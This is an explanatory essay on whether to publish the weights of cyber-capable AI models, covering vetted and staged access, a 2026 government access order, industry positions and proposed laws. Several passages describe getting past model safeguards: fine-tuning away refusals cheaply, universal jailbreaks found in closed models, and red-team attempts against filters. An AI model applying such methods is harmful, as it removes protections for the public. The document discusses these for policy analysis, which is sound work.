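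A delay can also give a developer time to discover that it shouldn't publish the weights at all. This works only if bad results can change the plan. Z.ai gave an approximate release date before the evaluation finished, and kept to it. If a test had shown that outsiders could easily remove the refusals, the useful response would have been to wait longer or publish a less capable version, because another week of refusal training would not have solved the problem.

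### Steps between open and closed

Developers can also publish the weights in stages, or keep them private but give people more access than a public chatbot does. Casper and colleagues describe several of these arrangements, some of which exist only in research.

| Arrangement | What users can do | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for vetted users | Use the model with fewer filters after the developer has checked who they are | Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's most capable hacking models |
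| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a private version that stays on the provider's computers | Some closed models |
| Staged release | Use the model as a selected partner first, or download it later | GLM-5.3 |
| Split deployment | Run part of the model themselves while the developer runs the rest | Research |
| Hardware locking | Run the model only on approved, secure hardware | Research |
| Encrypted model | Run weights they cannot read, on inputs that only the developer can encrypt | Research on far smaller models |

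Vetted access is the most developed of these. In October 2026, Anthropic divided its programme for security professionals into three access tiers and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. A host can also adjust the limits as it learns more. In June, OpenAI made its hacking model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this lasting requirement to register with Z.ai's temporary restrictions.

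Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can offer hosted fine-tuning to see what people try to turn the model into. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer doing this would not want to block harmful training data, because it would then miss the misuse it was trying to observe. Allowing such data makes sense only if the altered versions stay on the developer's computers and other safeguards limit what people can do with them.

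The arrangements that exist only in research have serious technical problems. With split deployment, attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and the two parts have to exchange data for every piece of text, which slows the model down. Encryption is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. Hardware locking needs specialised equipment that smaller organisations may not be able to afford.

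In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to offer abilities like those of Mythos Preview to the public. By June, it had released Claude Fable 5, which offered such abilities with strict filters against hacking. Outside and internal teams had first spent thousands of hours trying to get past the filters. Anthropic kept Mythos 5, a version without those filters, for vetted organisations. A developer that had already published the weights could not have restricted access in this way.

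### The access order of June 2026

Hosted access also leaves users dependent on the host and on the host's government. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

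The government feared that people could bypass the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said the order gave no details, and that a demonstration it had reviewed showed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government has not published its evidence, so it is hard to say whether the order was justified.

About two weeks later, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, DW reports. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what the company had changed in practice. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6's release to a small set of approved customers at the government's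 request.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the order. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026) says the company had announced the model the week before. For two weeks, only a small approved group could use Anthropic's best models, while anyone could download GLM-5.2. The order cannot have led Z.ai to build GLM-5.2, because training such a model takes far longer than four days.

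But the two models were not equivalent. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February that the order did not affect. The government was restricting a higher level of ability, which no open-weight model had yet reached. The episode is better evidence that a government has less control over open-weight models than over hosted ones. The government could get a hosted model switched off within hours over a suspected weakness in its safeguards, but it could do nothing comparable about copies of GLM-5.2.

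### Costs and objections

Withholding the weights disadvantages people who would never misuse them. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect attempts to get past the model's safeguards, so a hospital or law firm with strict duties of confidentiality may be unable to use it. Outside researchers also cannot examine a model's internals without the weights. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model nearly as good as the best closed ones.

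Restricted models also tend to be expensive. Once their free credits run out, Glasswing members pay $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Z.ai charges $4.40 for GLM-5.3, about one twenty-eighth as much. The head of the web company Vercel, whose engineers tested GLM-5.3, expected its low cost to be a boon for defenders.

Restrictions can also fail the people they are meant to favour. Closed models' security filters led Hugging Face to use GLM-5.2 instead when it investigated the July hack. The Stack blames government restrictions for that choice, but the government had lifted its order on Fable 5 by July 1.

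Vetting also lets a few companies and one government largely decide whose systems get protection first. By June, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Many of those left out would have used such a model to fix their own software. Admitting too few partners therefore defeats part of the purpose of the delay, but admitting too many makes it more likely that one of them will misuse the model.

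Another objection is that restraint by one developer only moves demand to another. Users who cannot get a closed model may adopt an open-weight one with fewer safeguards, which gives its developer more money and influence. Z.ai's share price rose by more than 2,000% between January and late June, which is some evidence of this. But KrASIA attributes the rise to GLM-5.2's progress towards the leading American models, and the shares might have risen without any restrictions.

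Like other arguments from marginal risk, the objection is strongest when an equivalent model is already available. Axios reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos. For those flaws, restricting Mythos did little to hold back attackers. The restriction mattered more for building complete attacks, where Mythos Preview was well ahead of every open-weight model until GLM-5.3.

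Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should improve security instead of restricting models, to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Anthropic also expects such abilities to spread, and presents Project Glasswing as a way to prepare for that. They disagree mainly about whether a few months of delay are worthwhile. The delay probably was worthwhile for a flaw like the one Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to impersonate a bank's website, and the maintainers released a fix before any comparable open-weight model existed. For the thousands of flaws that nobody had patched by the end of August, the delay only gave attackers a later start.

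A five-month delay would probably achieve less against biological weapons, because defences such as vaccines take long to prepare. Withholding the weights could still prevent harm from these weapons by keeping filters and monitoring in place.

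## Where do the parties place the limit of refusal training, and why do they differ?

Even the strongest defenders of open weights do not claim that refusal training constrains someone who has downloaded a model. In an open letter copied on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), more than 200 companies and other organisations accept that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace. The parties disagree about how dangerous a model must be before this becomes a reason not to publish it.

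OpenAI places the limit at a fixed level of ability. Anthropic considers the hacking skill that open-weight models reached in August 2026 too great for models to be released without strong safeguards. Moonshot AI aims not to go beyond what existing models can do. The letter's signers name no level of ability, and neither do the American and British institutes that test the models.

### Developers that set themselves a limit

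Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, so the company's limit for open weights is presumably at or below that level. After GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards "significantly increase" the abilities available to malicious hackers, though they added that defenders could benefit too.

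Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights. His objection to dangerous ones is that developers can hardly monitor them or apply guardrails, and cannot withdraw them. He wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. (Alignment risks are those of a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend.)

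Amodei does not say which test result should stop a release. He writes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to agree to it. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because biological weapons threaten China too. Without that agreement, the tests would constrain American developers but not the Chinese companies that published the strongest open-weight models of summer 2026.

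OpenAI places the limit at its High capability threshold, which it applied to gpt-oss after removing the model's refusals. That summer, it both defended open-weight models and warned about them. A capability threshold makes these positions compatible, because a company can favour publishing models below the threshold and oppose publishing those above it. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Within days, OpenAI had signed the letter defending such models. On August 17, its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are at or near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI told Axios that it wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, but had not explained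 how open weights would fit into it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also differ on outside checks. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version with neither provision.

Moonshot said in October that it aims not to extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability with open weights, which could mean two things. If the frontier is the best model of any kind, Moonshot could publish anything up to the level of the best closed model, and OpenAI rates its own closed model, Astra, as Critical. If the frontier is the best model that anyone can download, the limit is much lower, at about the level of GLM-5.3. In both cases, the limit rises whenever a rival releases a better model of that kind.

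Z.ai agrees that GLM-5.3's abilities could help attackers, and delayed releasing the weights for that reason. Its approach is to prepare defenders and then publish. Alongside the model it released OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for security flaws, according to a news item on traeai. The best argument for this approach is that organisations that cannot get vetted access to a closed model can use a cheap open one to find their own flaws. But it makes the limit depend on how well prepared defenders are, and they had only two weeks. Z.ai has since accepted, in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, that a developer should suspend some releases altogether, though the framework does not specify the level of ability at which this applies.

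### The case for open weights

Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the open letter on July 24 in his first post on X, when the letter had 25 signers. He wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", speed up innovation and enable sovereignty. Microsoft posted a longer list of signers that includes Google, Meta and Hugging Face, along with Amazon and Mistral, which both publish open-weight models.

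Much of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over their own data. On safety, the signers argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Some evidence supports this. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (wordings that get past a model's refusals on almost any subject) in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developers of those models can patch the jailbreaks.

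Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a big problem for research because scientists can modify and study open-weight models more freely.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes a more detailed argument against restriction:

1. Few countries can train an advanced model. Only 39 host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. For most of the others, downloading a model is the main way to get one they control.
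2. If governments close that route and offer no supervised alternative, people will turn to foreign hosted services, informal channels or suppliers outside Western regulation. American export controls on AI chips had a similar effect. The US Justice Department broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.
3. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk would not fall in proportion.

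Gomes also points out that refusals can be removed from closed models. Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning the model on ten examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, at a cost of less than $0.20.

The argument is convincing about ordinary users, who will look for another supplier if they lose the one they have. It is weaker about attackers, because restriction can still hinder them if the other suppliers offer worse models or can cut off their access. The GPT-3.5 result is only partly comparable, because a host can withdraw an altered version.

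Gomes would put the controls in the chips instead of restricting weights. The chips would keep a verifiable record of the jobs they run, and limit the computing power available for jobs without one. An international body would oversee this, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Unlike the developers' safeguards, these controls could affect a model after somebody has downloaded it.

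Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use are an obstacle. The limit would also have to be very low, because removing most of GLM-5.3's refusals took Anthropic about a thousandth of the GPU time that OpenAI spent training the much smaller gpt-oss-120b. A limit low enough to prevent this would also restrict much ordinary research.

### What governments require

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and to act as their capabilities grew, according to Toh and Jain. CAISI and the UK's AISI now monitor leading open-weight models by testing them and publishing how far they trail closed ones, but do not say what result should lead a developer to withhold the weights.

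The government has acted mostly on closed models. In June 2026 it got two of Anthropic's hosted models switched off, while the White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly left out open ones, according to The Next Web. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) says the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Amodei opposed this too, arguing that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios noted that American models had no detailed safety standards yet.

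By December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power for the government to block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they require:

- **The MONITOR Act** would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
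- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.
- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Approval before release suits open weights better than later enforcement, because a regulator cannot recall downloaded copies. But the regulator would have to decide whether to count a model's refusals when assessing it, and refusals made a large difference to gpt-oss-120b's results in biology. If the law left this choice open, the regulator could approve almost any open-weight model or hardly any capable one. The liability in the SAFE AI draft may also do little about altered models, because a user's deliberate attack with one is not obviously an unintended action of the model.

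American law would also be hard to enforce against a developer in China. It could stop American companies from hosting or using the weights, but copies would remain available elsewhere. Graham Webster of Stanford University told reporters that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, according to The Next Web. President Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing human control over AI.

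The EU's AI Act already covers some open-weight models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Article 53 exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Developers of open models with systemic risk have the same duties under Article 55 as developers of closed ones. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act sets no level of ability above which the weights must stay private.

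Training compute is also a rough guide to danger. Toh and Jain point out that the link between compute and ability weakens as training becomes more efficient, so a model below the compute threshold may be as dangerous as an older one above it. Gomes identifies a gap in the European Commission's guidelines. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, and removing refusals takes far too little compute to qualify. The original developer therefore has to anticipate what other people will do to the model.

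### Commercial interests

Nvidia sells more chips if many organisations run their own models. Artzi adds in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits when none of those organisations is large enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, also signed the letter, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. Z.ai's share price rose steeply as its open-weight models caught up with American ones.

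Companies that sell access to closed models gain if governments look harder at open ones. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading AI company that declined to sign the letter, as it prepared to sell shares to the public at a possible trillion-dollar valuation.

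Safety advocates have criticised Anthropic as well. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Commercial interests do not predict every position. OpenAI and Google make most of their AI income from closed models but signed the letter, though Forlini suggests that OpenAI may not want the government to decide which models companies can offer. Amodei opposed a ban that would have protected Anthropic from cheap competitors. The tests he prefers would also cost rivals money, but they would apply to Anthropic's models as well. A company's commercial motive is a reason to check its claims, and several of these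 claims can be checked.

### Absolute danger or added danger?

OpenAI's threshold and Amodei's tests are based on how much harm a model could do. Moonshot and Gomes are more concerned with what a release or a restriction would change. Others focus on the delay between a closed model and an open one of similar ability. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, calls a delay of 6 to 18 months a good balance between safety and openness. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a lead of about six months would give well-behaved closed models time to warn people and help them prepare for dangerous open ones.

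This view becomes less reassuring as the lag gets shorter. In July 2026, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for hacking, mostly below the range Lambert had in mind. Someone who accepted open weights because of the lag should therefore be less comfortable with them now.

To determine whether a particular release added danger, investigators would have to find out what attackers do when they lose access to a model. Suppose attackers who lost illegally resold access to other models did just as well with GLM-5.3, and those using GLM-5.3 would do just as well with resold access. Withholding either one would then have achieved little, and Anthropic would have less reason to object to GLM-5.3's release. If attackers did much more damage with a model that no provider could take away from them, Moonshot's kind of limit would be too loose.

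Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* gives a reason to expect the second result. Saxe thinks that most of the criminal economy isn't limited by any single difficult task, but that private AI agents could help with many different tasks. If so, tests of how well a model builds exploits would miss a lot of what attackers gain by running it unobserved.

### Possible harm or observed harm?

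Lambert has said more than most advocates of openness about what would prove him wrong. In early October 2026, in a passage he later quoted in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability people had feared in Claude Mythos. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more attacks by accelerating existing trends, without a step change in risk. He also thought those warning of disaster had made a falsifiable prediction and were likely to be wrong.

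A rush of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called Black October. In an October 25 podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert and Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong. Five days later, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that he was not an expert in computer security. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change that the whole software industry would have to make, and he gave more credit to those who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. He still thought people would cope, and he distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down.

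His original argument has a problem that the revision does not address. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after Anthropic's partners had spent almost five months looking for flaws with Mythos Preview. If the weights had leaked in April, attackers could have looked for those flaws while they were still unpatched, so a calm September is weaker evidence about an April leak than he assumed. April and September differ less for open-source projects, because their maintainers had patched so few of the reported flaws.

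A quiet month is also weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on one view such a model causes a major infrastructure failure every six months on average, and on the other it never does. Someone who starts out finding both views equally likely should still give the first a 46% chance after one quiet month, because 85% of months would be quiet even if it were true. That chance would fall to 27% after six quiet months and 12% after a quiet year.

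The warnings Lambert criticises are also hard to test. In April, Anthropic wrote that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe", but it didn't say when or define "severe". Its September report is about what attackers could do, and its claims can be true even if few have done it yet.

By his own distinction, Lambert should change his mind if investigators trace failures of power or water systems to open-weight models. The attempts in the FBI's December warning would not be enough. Anthropic should worry less about models at GLM-5.3's level if that model is widely available for a year and losses from hacking grow no faster than before, provided that victims report attacks reliably. A similar test would not work for biological weapons, because attempts are so rare.

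### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack on the company. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, wrote in The Batch that this was a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. In a report by The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated in the same report, saying that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

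The Hugging Face case shows that an unrestricted, openly available model can be useful in an emergency, but a closed model with fewer filters for vetted defenders might have worked as well. Hugging Face also has staff who know how to run a large model at short notice, and most hospitals don't.

The patching record supports Papadatos' position. Open-source maintainers already receive far more reports than they can deal with, so another tool for finding flaws would not help them much, though a model that also wrote and tested reliable fixes might. Open weights are most useful to defenders who have the staff to act on a model's findings but cannot get into a vetted programme.

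In its statement, Anthropic treats the balance between attackers and defenders in hacking as an open question. Amodei expects attackers to have the advantage in biology, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while preparing a defence takes years at best. The letter's signers write about cybersecurity and do not discuss how biology differs.

For hacking, the most useful measurement would compare how quickly organisations install fixes with how quickly attackers exploit the flaws that published fixes reveal. If organisations that used open-weight models installed fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws, and similar organisations without the models did not, Amodei would have good reason to accept the signers' claim. If attacks kept getting faster while hospitals and small companies still took weeks to update, the signers should abandon the claim,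 at least for models as capable as GLM-5.3.

### Who has to prove what?

Both sides say they want evidence, but they disagree about what should happen before it is available. The letter's signers ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. The American government started from the same position in 2024. Amodei wants the tests done first. Toh and Jain go further and would place a model with removable safeguards in a more restricted tier until its developer supplies evidence of safety. Practically every open-weight model has removable safeguards, so the burden of supplying evidence would fall almost entirely on developers.

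The argument for the stricter rule is stronger for catastrophic harms, because a developer can release a withheld model later but cannot recall one whose weights are already public. Opponents usually reply that nobody can prove a model safe. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss partly answers them by showing that a developer can at least test whether a model stays below a stated level of capability. Such tests are expensive, so requiring them for every model would favour the largest companies. Amodei would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities, which answers much of this objection if the exemption depends on a model's capability rather than its developer's size.

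The letter's signers would have reason to accept tests before release if serious attacks later came mainly from models that had scored above a threshold. If models kept scoring above the thresholds but did no unusual harm in years of wide use, the thresholds would be too low. The laboratory trial with novices, which found no clear benefit from AI, is a small piece of evidence that they are too low.

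Better technical safeguards could also narrow the dispute. Amodei mentions modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. If a large model trained this way kept its general abilities once the dangerous part was removed, and attackers could not easily train that part back in, a developer could publish the rest without settling who bears the burden of proof.
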